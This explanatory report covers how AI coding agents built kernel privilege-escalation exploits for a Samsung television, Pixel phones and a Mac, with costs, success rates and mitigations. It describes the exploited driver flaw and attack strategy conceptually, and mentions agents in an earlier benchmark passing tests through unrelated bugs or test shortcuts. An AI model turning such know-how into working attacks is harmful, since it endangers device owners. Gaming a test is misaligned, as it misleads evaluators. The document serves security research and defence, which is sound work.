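# AI coding agents and privilege-escalation bugs in consumer devices: the evidence and the dual-use question

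## What is a privilege-escalation bug, and why are consumer devices exposed to it?

A privilege-escalation bug is a software flaw that lets a program with limited rights take full control of the device it runs on. An attack that exploits such a flaw from code already running on the device is usually called local privilege escalation. In 2026 several teams reported that coding agents, which are language models that read code, run commands, see the results and try again, could do much of this specialist work. Researchers at the security company Calif used Anthropic's model Mythos Preview to help build an attack on an Apple M5 Mac. *Codex Hacked a Samsung TV* (Phan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent Codex took over a television. In *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026), an agent produced attacks that worked on Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones. Results on Windows were weaker in *Evaluating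 Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The best agent turned one of 20 known flaws into a working component of an attack unaided, and eight when it also had a sample program that triggers the flaw.

These reports raise the question of what the agents can actually do, and how much of the work people still did for them. They also raise the question of who gains from the agents' abilities, the people who repair devices or the people who break into them.

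### Programs, the kernel and root

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, hardware and permissions, which ordinary programs can't control directly. To open a file or send data, a program makes a request to the kernel (a system call), and the kernel checks whether the program's account has the necessary rights. Android, Google's operating system for phones, uses a Linux kernel and gives each app its own account. According to *Application Sandbox*, part of Google's official Android Open Source Project documentation, these separate accounts stop one app from reading another's data, and an attacker must generally compromise the kernel to break out of this isolation on a properly configured device.

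Root is the account with full control of a Linux, Android or macOS system; the Windows counterpart is SYSTEM. Suppose someone installs a free torch app that can do little more than switch on the light. If the app also carries a working attack on a kernel bug, it can gain root access and read the messages, photos and banking app data stored on the phone without showing a permission request.

Privilege escalation requires a foothold, the limited access that lets an attacker run code on the device. The torch app had one because the phone's owner installed it. If the victim installs nothing, the attacker needs a different kind of flaw to get a foothold, often one in software that handles outside data, such as a browser. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) describes one such flaw, in the Android code that makes preview images, which could let an attacker run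 code on a phone without the owner tapping anything. A full remote attack may therefore need two flaws, one to run code on the device and another to gain root access.

### From bug to exploit chain

Most of these bugs are memory-handling errors. The kernel writes past the end of the space it reserved for some data, or keeps using memory it has already released. These two errors account for 27 of the 40 Linux and Windows flaws that Jang and colleagues collected. Others are permission errors, where part of the kernel makes a powerful function available to programs that shouldn't have access to it.

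An attacker who knows about a bug still has much to do before controlling a device. The first step is usually a proof of concept, an input or program that triggers the bug without necessarily gaining the attacker anything. Often the visible result is a crash, which proves that the bug is real and reachable but is of little use to the attacker. The attacker next has to arrange the contents of memory so that the bug corrupts a chosen location in a chosen way. This produces an exploit primitive, a single controlled ability such as writing a chosen value to a chosen memory address.

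Jang and colleagues tested agents for five primitives: finding where the kernel sits in memory, redirecting the processor to a chosen address, reading a particular block of the kernel's working memory, overwriting such a block, and writing to any address. In their Windows test, the checking software picks a new address and value before each task. The agent succeeds only if that exact value appears at that exact address, so causing a crash is not enough.

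An exploit chain combines several bugs or primitives to reach full control. Calif's attack on the Mac, for instance, combined two vulnerabilities with several techniques. Sometimes one strong primitive is nearly enough, because the kernel keeps a record of each program's rights in memory, and a program that can overwrite its own record can become root without any further steps.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes exploiting a bug as climbing a ladder. For V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it divides the process into 16 separately tested abilities, from executing the faulty line to running code of the attacker's choice. The upper rungs require different skills from the lower ones, so finding or triggering a bug is weak evidence that an agent could take over a device. Much of the disagreement about what agents can do comes from people talking about different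 rungs.

### Defences that raise the price

Manufacturers assume that some bugs will always remain, so they add mitigations, which make bugs harder to exploit without removing them. Five of these mitigations are relevant to the 2026 cases.

The app sandbox keeps each program inside its own account and, on Android since version 8.0, also limits the system calls an app may make. As a result, an app cannot reach many kernel bugs. When Shehada and Qian's agent tried to trigger 152 Linux flaws from an ordinary Android app, 114 attempts failed, and permission restrictions accounted for over 60% of those failures.

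SELinux, an access-control system, adds a second set of rules that the kernel enforces on programs running under any account, including root. Shehada and Qian therefore counted an attack as successful only if the attacking app gained root, switched off SELinux's enforcement, and read a protected file.

Kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR) places the kernel at an unpredictable position in memory, so an attacker who can write to any address still does not know which one to target. How much this helps depends on the system. Jang and colleagues note that on Windows, a program without special rights can learn the necessary kernel addresses through ordinary interfaces.

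Control-flow integrity limits where the kernel can jump when it calls a function through a stored address. This blocks attacks that divert the kernel into code the attacker chooses. It offers much less protection against attacks that change only data, such as the exploit on the M5 Mac.

Hardware memory tagging builds part of the defence into the chip. The processor tags each block of memory and each pointer (a stored address) allowed to access it, and blocks access if the tags don't match. Apple's version is called Memory Integrity Enforcement. 9to5Mac's *Calif team details how Anthropic Mythos helped build a working macOS exploit* (2026) traces it to a specification that the chip designer Arm published in 2019. Calif says that Apple spent five years on it, and that Calif's team, working with Mythos Preview, had a working exploit six days after finding the bugs.

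Memory tagging still has value despite that result. Calif writes that Apple never meant the system to be hacker-proof, and describes mitigations in general as a way to make exploitation more expensive. But such a defence depends on the price of expert labour, which coding agents might change.

### Why phones and televisions stay vulnerable

Much of the kernel code on a consumer device comes from companies other than the one that wrote the operating system. The Android Open Source Project distinguishes Google's generic kernel, common to all devices, from the modules that chip and device makers add for their own hardware, typically drivers for graphics, cameras and modems. These drivers run inside the kernel, so a mistake in one can be as serious as a mistake in Linux itself. Of Google's 216 fixes for November 2026, 97 concern the kernel and hardware components, including parts from Arm, Imagination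 Technologies, MediaTek, Unisoc and Qualcomm, according to Focus.ua's Ukrainian summary, *ОС Android нужно обязательно обновить в ноябре* (2026). Each phone maker has to work out which fixes apply to its models.

The kernels are also old, sometimes on the day of purchase. According to a timetable in *Android Device Longevity* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2024), Linux 4.14 dates from November 2017, Google still allowed it in devices that launched with Android 11 in September 2020, and support ended in January 2024. The buyer of such a phone got a kernel that was almost three years old and would receive fixes for a little over three more. The Samsung television in Phan's experiment ran a kernel from the even older 4.1 series.

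Linux developers raised support for long-term kernel versions to six years in 2017, but TechSpot reported that they later cut it back to two. Google supports its Android kernels for longer than that, though it now promises four years for new versions, down from six. The Android Open Source Project warns that devices are "considered to be vulnerable" once support for their kernel ends. Versions of the Android operating system also lose support, and Cybernews puts the share of active Android devices on versions without security support at 43.6%.

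Even a supported Android version may not receive every security fix. The developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused variant of Android, claim that Google has told manufacturers it will provide older releases with far fewer fixes for the flaws it finds internally. If they are right, a phone could display an up-to-date patch level and still lack known fixes. CyberInsider's *GrapheneOS says Google will cut security backports for older Android releases* reported the claim without any confirmation from Google.

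### The route of a fix from Linux to a phone

A fix for a Linux kernel bug goes first into the mainline, the main version of Linux, where anyone can read it. Maintainers then copy it into the long-term versions. Google merges each long-term release into its Android common kernel, normally as soon as it appears, and builds a generic kernel from the result. The Android Open Source Project's *Generic Kernel Image (GKI) project* requires new devices with kernel 5.10 or later to ship this generic kernel, so that manufacturers can deliver fixes to the core kernel without reworking their drivers.

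A phone uses a dated release branch, a snapshot of the common kernel to which Google adds only selected fixes. Shehada and Qian found that a Pixel could receive regular kernel updates and still lack a fix that was already elsewhere in Google's code, because the fix never reached the phone's branch. The manufacturer must also combine the kernel with its own modules, test the firmware and, in some regions, get approval from mobile carriers. The owner then has to install the update.

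Google also publishes the Android Security Bulletin, a list of the vulnerabilities it has fixed. According to Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025), manufacturers used to see a private version about 30 days earlier, because publishing the fixes immediately would have exposed the flaws before anyone could ship an update. Since 2025 Google has sent only the most urgent fixes monthly and most of the others quarterly. Manufacturers therefore have less to do each month and get several months' notice of the larger releases. GrapheneOS objected that longer notice also allows more time for a leak, since tens of thousands of engineers can see the private version. The secrecy ends soon after the bulletin is published. In March 2026, the Android Open Source Project (2026) promised to release the source code of that bulletin's fixes within 48 hours. The secrecy protects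 very little if Linux developers have already fixed the bug in public.

Help Net Security's *Android apps can now check security patches down to individual device components* (2026) describes new Google software libraries that let app developers see which security patches are installed on a phone, which are available for that model, and which Google has published. A patch that is published but not available for the model suggests a delay by the manufacturer, while one that is available but not installed suggests a delay by the owner.

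Because of this long route, security researchers distinguish two kinds of vulnerability. A zero-day is one for which no fix exists when someone finds or uses it, as with the Mac bugs that Calif reported to Apple in person. An n-day is one whose fix is public but missing from some devices. Attackers don't have to search for an n-day from scratch, because they can locate the faulty code by comparing the versions before and after the fix. Patch delay, the time between a public fix and its arrival on a device, limits how long they can use it. Shehada and Qian measured a median patch delay of 181 days on Pixel phones.

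### How a coding agent works on such a bug

A coding agent needs a harness, which is the software, tools and test machines it works through. The agent reads the source code, guesses at the flaw and writes a small program to test the guess. It then runs the program, reads the output or crash log, revises the guess and tries again. Lee and Brumley allowed each attempt up to 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one tool use. Jang and colleagues stopped their agents after 200 tool calls on Linux and 300 on Windows.

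Kernel bugs suit this way of working surprisingly well. A wrong guess often produces a crash with a detailed log, and the agent can easily try again in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that restarts in a clean state. The harness can also give the agent information that a real attacker would not have on the victim's device. Shehada and Qian supplied the kernel's source code and root access to a practice machine so that the agent could watch the kernel while it experimented, but the finished app had to work without that access. Since people choose the target, build the harness and sometimes correct the agent, a result reflects their contributions as well as the model's ability.

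An agent's claim that it has reached root is weak evidence, so Shehada and Qian tested each finished app on a separate, freshly started virtual phone that the agent could not touch. They placed a new secret in a protected file, and the app passed only if it became root, disabled SELinux's enforcement and retrieved the secret. Since an agent might still have passed through an unrelated bug or a shortcut in the test, they had a second model review every successful exploit and confirm that it used the intended flaw.

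## How did a coding agent gain root on a Samsung television?

Calif published the Samsung television experiment, done in partnership with OpenAI, in April 2026. Its team had already broken into the television's web browser, and Phan says the experiment tested whether an agent could get from there to full control. Codex did so with regular help from the people watching it.

### What the people supplied

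The foothold was a shell, a command line that runs whatever someone types into it, with the browser's limited rights. Calif's team also gave Codex:

- a second computer, where Codex could build programs for the television's processor, send it commands and read the results in log files;
- source code that Samsung had released for the same family of television software, including its hardware drivers;
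- a way round Samsung's ban on unsigned programs, in the form of a helper the team already had;
- basic facts about the television, such as the browser's account number, the kernel version and a list of the hardware interfaces on the device.

The team first asked Codex to find a vulnerability that led to root, and suggested looking in the device drivers or among publicly known vulnerabilities. The team later told Codex to confirm that the flaw existed in the source code, was present on the television and could be reached with the browser's privileges. According to Phan, nobody told Codex which driver to examine or which part of memory to change.

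### A driver that opened up the memory

The kernel gives each program its own set of addresses, translates them into locations in physical memory, and blocks access to locations that belong to the kernel or other programs. A driver sometimes has to share part of physical memory with a program, for instance to move data quickly to and from the hardware. To do this safely, the driver must check which part the program is requesting.

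The driver that Codex found did not make this check. It was one of a set of drivers from Novatek Microelectronics that Samsung had shipped with the television, and Samsung's settings let every program use it. A program could name any stretch of physical memory, and the driver would let the program read and write there. The driver checked that the request was in the right form, but not whether the program was entitled to use that memory.

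Samsung's software contained two mistakes, the open permissions and the missing check, and correcting either one would probably have stopped this attack. Together they gave the browser access to the kernel's data, including the record of which account each program runs under. Codex could change that record to make its own process run as root. Since the attack changed only data, control-flow integrity would have done little to stop it.

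### What Codex worked out

Codex first narrowed the list of drivers to the Novatek family because those drivers were running on the television, were accessible from the browser and appeared in the source code. It then read the code and found the missing check.

The flaw was still unconfirmed, because the released source might not have matched the software on the television. Testing it was risky, since a write to the wrong place could crash the device. Codex found a related driver that revealed the location of memory the driver used to exchange data with the hardware, which gave the agent a fairly safe place to test. It read the memory, wrote a test value and read the value back, confirming that the browser could change physical memory.

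The agent still had to decide what to overwrite. Phan writes that the team never mentioned the kernel's identity records or explained how to recognise one. Codex chose them itself, and used the browser's account number to help pick out the right record among hundreds of megabytes of other data. It also needed the layout of the television's memory, but the browser had no permission to read the usual description. When a team member pointed this out, Codex found the information elsewhere on the system.

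When the finished program ran, the television's output showed that the shell belonged to root but still had the browser's security label. Samsung's televisions use these labels in Smack, an access-control system comparable to SELinux. Phan reports no test of whether the attack also defeated Smack, as Shehada and Qian required for SELinux. A program that can rewrite physical memory could probably change its own label, but the experiment did not demonstrate this.

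### Where people stepped in

Phan is open about the amount of steering. He writes that Codex was at times about to go off track, and that the work could not have been completed without a real exchange between the agent and the team. He quotes several of the corrections:

- Someone noticed that Codex planned to overwrite a counter in a way that might make a loop run out of control.
- Codex asked the person to transfer, build and run a program, although it could do all of this itself.
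- It confused the address of the second computer with that of the television.
- The television froze after something Codex had done.
- Codex struggled to repeat a step that it had carried out earlier.

Most of these corrections required attention more than expertise. Anyone watching could have noticed that the television had frozen, but the warning about the loop took programming knowledge. A beginner might have let the agent continue.

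The quoted remarks don't show how often the team intervened or whether other messages contained more substantial hints. Phan lists Codex's own technical report, the exploit code and the relevant Samsung source among the published files, but no complete log of the session. Outsiders therefore can't measure precisely how much the team contributed.

### Was the television too easy a target?

Many readers of Phan's post were unimpressed. One commenter on Hacker News joked that even GPT-2, OpenAI's primitive language model from 2019, could hack a Samsung television. Phan notes that the hacked television was an older model with an outdated browser and kernel.

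People had rooted Samsung televisions without an agent. *Rooting Samsung Q60T Smart TV* (Fargues and Boutoille, 2022) describes an attack that began with browser flaws and continued with privilege escalation. Contestants had also targeted that model several times at Pwn2Own, a hacking competition, where the reward was $20,000.

The flaw was also unusually easy to exploit, because the driver provided a powerful primitive with little more than a request. Codex's success is therefore weak evidence that it could exploit a subtle memory error on a well-defended phone.

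A Hacker News commenter, mschuster91, blamed flaws like this one on the way companies build such devices: a chip supplier writes a barely working driver, a second company bundles it with other software, and a third sells the finished product without a security audit. This is one person's opinion, but it fits the Samsung television, where the faulty driver came with Novatek's software. If other manufacturers work the same way, agents that can find only simple flaws could still compromise many home devices.

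#### The source code

Other commenters objected that Codex had the source code, which is much easier to read than the machine code a device runs. One said language models reason inconsistently about machine code, while others reported good results when they gave the agent tools that translate it into a more readable form. Without the source code, Codex would probably have been slower and less likely to succeed, though these anecdotes don't show by how much. But Samsung had released the code, so using it did not make the test unrealistic.

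#### The foothold

Codex also began with a foothold, which one commenter called the hardest part of the attack. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) (Pwn2Own) Samsung Q60T TV Internet Browser Type-Confusion Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2021) describes an earlier foothold of this kind, a flaw that let a malicious web page run code on that model with the rights of the attacked process. The organisation, which passes researchers' findings to manufacturers, reported the flaw to Samsung in November 2020 and published it in April 2021 with no patch available.

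A different researcher, hdbreaker, used an agent for this earlier stage. *Pwning Samsung TV Browser* describes how hdbreaker gained a browser-level shell on a 2025 Samsung television with help from Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.8. The television's browser was based on a version of Chrome from late 2023 and still contained a publicly known flaw. The published attack was written for Windows computers, and hdbreaker estimates that adapting it to the television meant redoing close to 80% of it. Samsung's version of the browser was not publicly available, so part of the work was copying it from the television's memory.

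Claude sped up the work but could not finish it alone. hdbreaker, who chose the direction and made the decisions, says Claude judged some parts of the attack too risky or unsafe, and made errors or kept pursuing dead ends when nobody corrected it. Together, the two projects cover both halves of a remote attack on a Samsung television, but they involved different televisions and AI models, and an experienced person guided the agent in each. Phan calls a complete attack by the AI the obvious next step.

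#### The person as the real attacker

One Hacker News commenter compared Codex to a hammer, which gets no credit for driving in a nail. Another replied that he would credit the hammer if he could just point at a wall and say "nail".

The comparison is partly fair. Calif's team chose the television, broke into its browser, built the harness and corrected the agent's mistakes. In their opening instruction, they named device drivers as a likely place to look, and they supplied a list of interfaces that included the faulty one. Both narrowed the search considerably.

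Codex selected the driver, recognised the missing check, devised a test and decided which data to change. A company would normally hire a specialist to make these decisions, so the experiment is better described as a joint attack than as people using a tool. Codex did much of the technical work, and people guided it. The experiment doesn't show whether someone without Calif's experience could have done the same, because no such person tried.

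### What a single success can show

The experiment shows that, under these conditions, a coding agent could find and exploit a privilege-escalation flaw on a real consumer device at least once. The basic result is hard to doubt because output from the television showed that the shell had become root.

Phan's account gives almost no evidence of how reliably Codex could gain root on the television again. It omits the model version, the time taken, the cost and the number of attempts. One success in 50 attempts would suggest much lower reliability than one success in one attempt. Calif did give dates for its later exploit on an Apple Mac, so readers could at least see how long that team needed.

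The experiment also had no control group. Without Codex, the same researchers might have found the flaw in an afternoon or needed several weeks, and the agent's value depends heavily on which. A better test would compare similar researchers working with and without the agent, on several televisions with different flaws. It would also include some beginners and some runs in which nobody corrected the agent.

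The people steering Codex could see its ideas and had the expertise to judge them, so even a brief reaction from them might have encouraged the agent to pursue a good lead or drop a bad one. Publication may also bias the evidence, because a security company and an AI developer have more reason to publicise a successful attack than a failed session.

### Which televisions were affected, and did Samsung respond?

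Phan names Samsung's internal software platform and the kernel version, but not the television's model number. The T5300 is a plausible guess, because one of the published files has "t5300" in its name and the model on Samsung's support page, *40" T5300 HD Smart TV 2020*, would fit his description of an older set. Calif has not confirmed the model. Other televisions built on the same platform may contain the same driver, though Phan describes a test on only one device.

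Samsung does not appear to have commented publicly on the flaw, assigned it an identifier or published an advisory about it. Phan doesn't mention reporting it to the company in his account, which Calif released with the exploit code. An unnamed reader commented on Calif's blog, without providing evidence, that Samsung had fixed the issue in 2020 and that an update was still available.

If the reader is right, the flaw was an n-day on a television that had missed an update, and owners who had installed the update were safe. Codex would then have rediscovered a known flaw, which would make the result less novel but would not mean that Codex had copied a ready-made attack. Phan does not say whether he checked for earlier public descriptions of the flaw, so its novelty remains uncertain.

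Samsung has handled other reports about its televisions in the usual way. *Samsung Tizen OS Through Version 9.0* (2026), by the security company Bishop Fox, describes a different flaw, which let an attacker run commands on a television with developer mode switched on. Bishop Fox contacted Samsung in October 2025, and Samsung acknowledged the problem about four weeks later. That flaw has a Samsung tracking number. Calif's flaw has none, which could mean that nobody reported it, that Samsung considered it fixed, or that Samsung has published nothing about it.

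### Agents on other home devices

People have also described using agents on cameras, routers and other home equipment. Much of this is reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a product works by examining it from the outside or studying its software. It can lead to an attack, but owners also do it to repair a device or add features the manufacturer left out.

*TP-Link Tapo C200* (2025), by the security researcher Simone Margaritelli, describes using AI to help find memory-handling errors and secret keys built into the software of a home camera that cost less than 20 euros. More than 25,000 of these cameras may be reachable from the internet, according to CyberInsider. The flaws were serious, but finding them is different from going from a limited account to root, as Codex did.

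Several commenters on Phan's post described experiments of their own:

- alfanick spent about half a day with Codex working out how a TP-Link router encrypted its communications, and ended up with a tool for reading the router's statistics. He owned the router and already knew its administrator password.
- srcreigh tried something similar with the encrypted backup file of another router. Neither he nor Codex could work out the encryption.
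- ssl-3 asked Codex to investigate a professional audio processor that took five or six minutes to start. Codex concluded that the device probably had a known flaw in its remote-login software and planned a test, but the owner stopped there for fear of breaking it.
- petercooper asked Claude Code to do something fun with his Bluetooth devices. It found a set of unprotected lights in his daughter's room, made them display a rainbow effect and documented how to control them.

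These accounts are anonymous, and nobody has checked them independently. People are also more likely to post about interesting successes, so failures are probably more common than the discussion suggests. Still, the failed attempt on the backup file and the untested plan for the audio processor are reminders that an agent's confident analysis may not lead to access.

Another researcher, known as log4j, used OpenAI's tools to study how his own 2025 Samsung television collected data for advertising. Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* reports that OpenAI then banned his account for cyber abuse. He denies using the tools to find or exploit vulnerabilities. An OpenAI engineer says in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* that such blocks are largely accidental and that Codex does not prohibit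 reverse engineering.

The same article describes how Matt Brown, a security consultant, used GLM 5.3 to identify hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor attached to his propane tank. GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. As with the lights and the router, he learned how to communicate with a device he owned. None of these accounts describes an agent that started with limited rights on a home device and reached root, and none involves a games console.

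## Can agents turn public Linux fixes into Android exploits?

The Samsung television experiment produced one success but no count of failures. Shehada and Qian, of the University of California, Riverside, counted both in a much larger test on Android. They gave an agent the public fixes for known Linux flaws and told it to attack versions of Android that still lacked them. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercially available OpenAI model, and received no hints about how to attack. It built 17 exploits that gave an ordinary app root access. Their paper is a November 2026 preprint, released before formal peer review.

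The median patch delay on Pixel phones is 181 days, so an attacker who can build an exploit in a day has months to use it.

### From 10,301 flaws to 17 exploits

Most Linux flaws can't be used to attack an Android phone, because Android leaves out much of Linux and stops apps from reaching much of the rest. Shehada and Qian therefore filtered the flaws in stages, starting with the check that took the least effort.

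| Stage | Flaws left | Share of previous stage | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published Linux vulnerabilities | 10,301 | – | – |
| In code an Android app might reach | 1,233 | 12.0% | none |
| Might corrupt memory or leak its contents | 612 | 49.6% | $749 |
| Apparently present and reachable on an Android release | 152 | 24.8% | $416 |
| Triggered from an ordinary app | 38 | 25.0% | $1,129 |
| Verified as a full escalation to root | 17 | 44.7% | $26,477 |

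The fees are estimates based on OpenAI's published prices, rounded to the dollar. The last fee is the total minus the fees for the earlier stages.

All 10,301 vulnerabilities became public between January 2024 and September 2026, almost half of them in 2026. Each has a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of security flaws. A program that used no AI first removed flaws in parts of Linux that an Android app certainly can't reach, and flaws described as requiring an attacker to have special rights.

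A language model then read each remaining fix and the surrounding code. It kept flaws that might corrupt memory or reveal its contents, even when in doubt, and dropped those that could only crash the system or waste its resources. Next, it looked for an Android kernel release from the year before the fix that contained the faulty code, had the necessary features switched on and let ordinary apps reach them. It could try up to three releases for each flaw.

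The next step was the first to involve running code. For each of the 152 remaining flaws, the agent had to write a program that triggered the flaw from an ordinary app on Cuttlefish, Google's virtual Android phone. It had the text of the fix and instructions for using the virtual phone, but no ready-made proof of concept. A crash counted only if the evidence connected it to the right flaw.

The agent failed on 114 of the 152 flaws, mostly because of permission restrictions. About 20% of the failures were caused by features missing from the kernel's settings. The model had checked for both problems by reading the code and had passed these flaws. Its reading evidently predicted poorly what an app could do on a running phone.

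For each of the 38 remaining flaws, the researchers continued the same session and told the agent to turn the bug into full control of the phone and package the attack as an app. They supplied no techniques or templates. Seventeen runs succeeded, about one for every 600 vulnerabilities in the starting set. Although that is a small fraction, an attacker needs only one flaw that the victim's phone still has.

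### Did the exploits really work?

Exploits written by language models often don't work. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that hundreds of useless proofs of concept appeared online after two flaws were fixed in October 2026 in PHP, a programming language used on many websites. Security specialists had to check each one.

Shehada and Qian relied instead on their blind test, in which each app had to read a new secret on a fresh virtual phone. An ordinary program ran the test, so a persuasive explanation from the agent could not affect the verdict. The agent learned only whether the app had passed and, if not, a short reason why. It could revise the app on its practice machine and submit it again. A pass is good evidence that an exploit can work, but weak evidence of its reliability, since an unreliable exploit might pass after repeated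 submissions.

A pass also doesn't show which flaw the app used. In ExploitGym, an earlier benchmark, agents could reach the goal through an unrelated bug or a shortcut in the test. Shehada and Qian adopted ExploitGym's remedy, a second language model that traced each attack from the trigger to root access. This model checked the app's code, the record of the agent's work and the test results for unrelated flaws, help from a privileged program and leftovers from earlier tests.

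All 17 exploits passed the review. A model reviewing another's work can miss things, but Shehada and Qian also read the code of all 17 themselves when they studied the agent's techniques.

The agent could still have remembered an existing attack from its training data, although it had no general web access to look one up. People had already published exploits for ten of the 38 flaws, and the agent succeeded on seven of those. It also succeeded on ten of the 28 flaws for which the researchers found no earlier public exploit, and memory of a finished attack can't easily explain those successes. The higher success rate on flaws with published exploits might reflect some memorisation, or just the fact that people publish exploits for flaws that can be exploited.

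### What a working exploit costs

The median successful exploit cost $321 in model fees and took 14.3 hours of active agent time. Those figures leave out failed attempts, which an attacker also has to pay for because nobody knows beforehand which flaws will lead to root.

Shehada and Qian give enough detail to work out the full bill:

- $749 to judge the effects of 1,233 flaws;
- $416 to look for Android releases that contained them;
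- $426 for the 114 flaws that the agent could not trigger;
- $6,488 for the 17 successful runs;
- $20,692 for the 21 unsuccessful runs.

This comes to about $28,770, or $1,692 per exploit. Unsuccessful runs accounted for 72% of the total. They cost $985 each on average, compared with $382 for a successful run, because many ran until they reached the $1,250 spending limit.

An attacker might save money by giving up sooner on flaws that are expensive to trigger. Flaws that later led to an exploit had cost about $9 to trigger on average, compared with $26 for the others. But a lower spending limit would also have cut off some of the more expensive successes, and the averages don't show how many.

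The bill doesn't include people's time, the 128-processor server, the phones or any work after an exploit first passed the test. It also depends on starting from flaws with CVE numbers. Linux developers made more than 200,000 changes in the same period, and the researchers estimate that running just the first AI filter on all of them would have cost about $15,000. An attacker who wanted to act before a fix got a CVE number would have to pay roughly that much.

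*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had built root exploits for ordinary Linux at roughly $1,280 per vulnerability. The figures are close, but the comparison is only rough because OpenAI used an unreleased model and attacked a different system.

It is harder to compare the agent with an expert. A researcher at Project Zero (2026), Google's team for finding serious vulnerabilities, needed less than a day to write a full exploit for one Pixel 10 flaw. That is in the same range as the agent's median time, though the flaw was in a driver and unusually easy to exploit. Shehada and Qian did not give their 38 flaws to human specialists, so their experiment didn't measure how much time or money the agent saved. It does show that a buyer can get this work done without hiring a specialist for each flaw, and can run several attempts at once.

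### Reliability and transfer to real phones

Shehada and Qian ran each exploit ten times, using a fresh virtual phone each time. The median success rate was 90%, and 143 of the 170 trials succeeded. Seven exploits worked every time, eight worked eight or nine times, one worked three times, and one worked once. With only ten trials per exploit, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 72%.

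When an exploit worked less than 80% of the time, the researchers told the agent to improve it. In one case the agent raised the score from four to ten out of ten for less than $8. In another it spent $305 and the score stayed at three.

Much of the difference came from timing. Some flaws, called race conditions, appear only when two parts of the kernel use the same data at almost the same moment. An exploit for one of these flaws has to act within a very short time, and other activity on the phone can make it fail. The seven exploits with perfect scores either didn't depend on timing or could safely try again after failing.

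#### Other kernel versions

A kernel exploit usually relies on details of one version, such as the position of a record in memory. The researchers had the agent adapt each exploit to a newer release of the same kernel version, and then to a neighbouring version. All 34 attempts succeeded, although for one flaw both attempts used the same destination kernel. The median cost was about $12 for the newer release and $33 for the neighbouring version.

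Some moves required almost no changes, and one exploit's attack code worked on both kernels unmodified. The most expensive move cost $838 because the other kernel lacked features that the attack depended on, so the agent had to redesign much of the attack. Still, the low median costs suggest that the first exploit for a flaw is the expensive one, and that an attacker could keep it working across updates fairly cheaply until the fix arrives.

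#### Pixel 9 and Pixel 10

The researchers also tested nine of the exploits on real phones. Someone had to install old firmware by hand and recover the phone when something went wrong, so they did not test all 17. The agent succeeded in 12 of 14 trials:

- six of six on the Pixel 10 with Android 16;
- three of four on the Pixel 9 with Android 16;
- three of four on the Pixel 9 with Android 14.

Each of the nine exploits worked on at least one phone. Both failures involved the same flaw, which the agent could not exploit on the Pixel 9 because of differences in timing.

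The "12 of 14" figure does not measure reliability, because a trial succeeded if the agent could produce a version that passed the test on that phone, however often it would have passed again. An exploit's score on a virtual phone is also an uncertain guide to its behaviour on a real one. The exploit that worked only once in ten attempts on the virtual phone passed on both Pixel models, while the one that failed on the Pixel 9 had a perfect score on the virtual phone.

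### Why 21 runs failed

Of the 21 unsuccessful runs, 16 reached the spending limit. In the other five, the agent concluded that the flaw offered no viable way to gain root access, for instance because it could damage only unused padding.

Most of the runs that ran out of money had made real progress. The agent had often gained some control over the kernel's memory, but only with help from debugging tools on its practice machine, which could pause the kernel at a convenient moment or reveal an address. It then spent the rest of its budget trying to get the same control without those tools. In two runs, the agent had reached root on the practice machine but could not make the app reliable enough to pass the blind test.

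Three of these flaws are especially informative because people had already published working exploits for them. Shehada and Qian describe a different obstacle in each case:

- One flaw depended on timing. The agent's attack worked when a debugging tool held the kernel still, but from an ordinary app it either missed its moment or crashed the phone.
- In another run, the agent reached root with a program started through a developer connection. When it turned the program into an app, the memory layout changed and the attack stopped working.
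- In the run on a flaw called Bad Epoll, an app reached root and switched off SELinux's enforcement. The attack had damaged other parts of the kernel, however, and the app stalled before it could retrieve the secret.

Anthropic's Mythos had earlier reviewed the section of code containing Bad Epoll and found a related flaw but missed this one, according to Notebookcheck's *Bad Epoll*. The security researcher Jaeyoung Chung found it instead. The agent that later tried to exploit Bad Epoll knew about the flaw but could not quite finish the attack.

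STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) describes how an exploit developer used AI on a timing-dependent flaw in desktop Linux while preparing for a hacking competition. The AI helped to find the bug, trigger it and improve the timing. But the developer found its reasoning weak, noticed clear blind spots, and still had to rely on personal judgement for the fine-tuning. This is one person's experience, though it matches the pattern on Android quite well.

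The agent might still exploit some of the 16 remaining flaws on another attempt, because its choices vary from one run to the next. Shehada and Qian expect that spending more money, or including some expert advice in the instructions, would produce more exploits, so they treat 17 as a minimum. That is reasonable for the number of exploitable flaws, but spending more would also raise the total cost, and the cost per exploit could rise or fall.

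### Did the agent invent anything?

Shehada and Qian consider two strategies and three techniques in the exploits to be new. Broadly, the strategies are routes past Android's defences, while the techniques help an attacker control memory and timing. OpenAI had made a similar claim about its Linux exploits but gave no technical details. Shehada and Qian describe their examples, so other specialists can dispute whether they are new.

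The agent mostly used methods that human researchers had already published, combining them to suit each flaw. "New" here means that the two researchers know of no earlier published example, though someone may have used the same idea privately.

The claim matters because Android's mitigations block many of the standard methods for attacking Linux, so they would stop the agent more often if it could only repeat those methods. The ability to find substitutes for blocked methods is more worrying, though five examples across 17 exploits are too few to show how common it is. The runs also shared no information with each other, and in one the agent settled for a clumsier technique than it had found in another.

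### How far the result reaches

For each flaw, the agent started with the location of the faulty code and the corrected version. Exploiting a zero-day would also require discovering the flaw, which the agent did not do, so the 17 successes are evidence only about n-days.

The Pixels ran old firmware that lacked the relevant fixes, and an owner with newer firmware might have been safe. Shehada and Qian respond that their 17 flaws together cover the whole life of both phone models, which would let an attacker move from one flaw to the next without losing access. This slightly overstates what an attacker who depends on public information could do. By their own count, 64.1% of the Pixel firmware releases they examined contained one of these flaws with an already public CVE number on the day of release, which is a high share but leaves more than a third of the releases without one.

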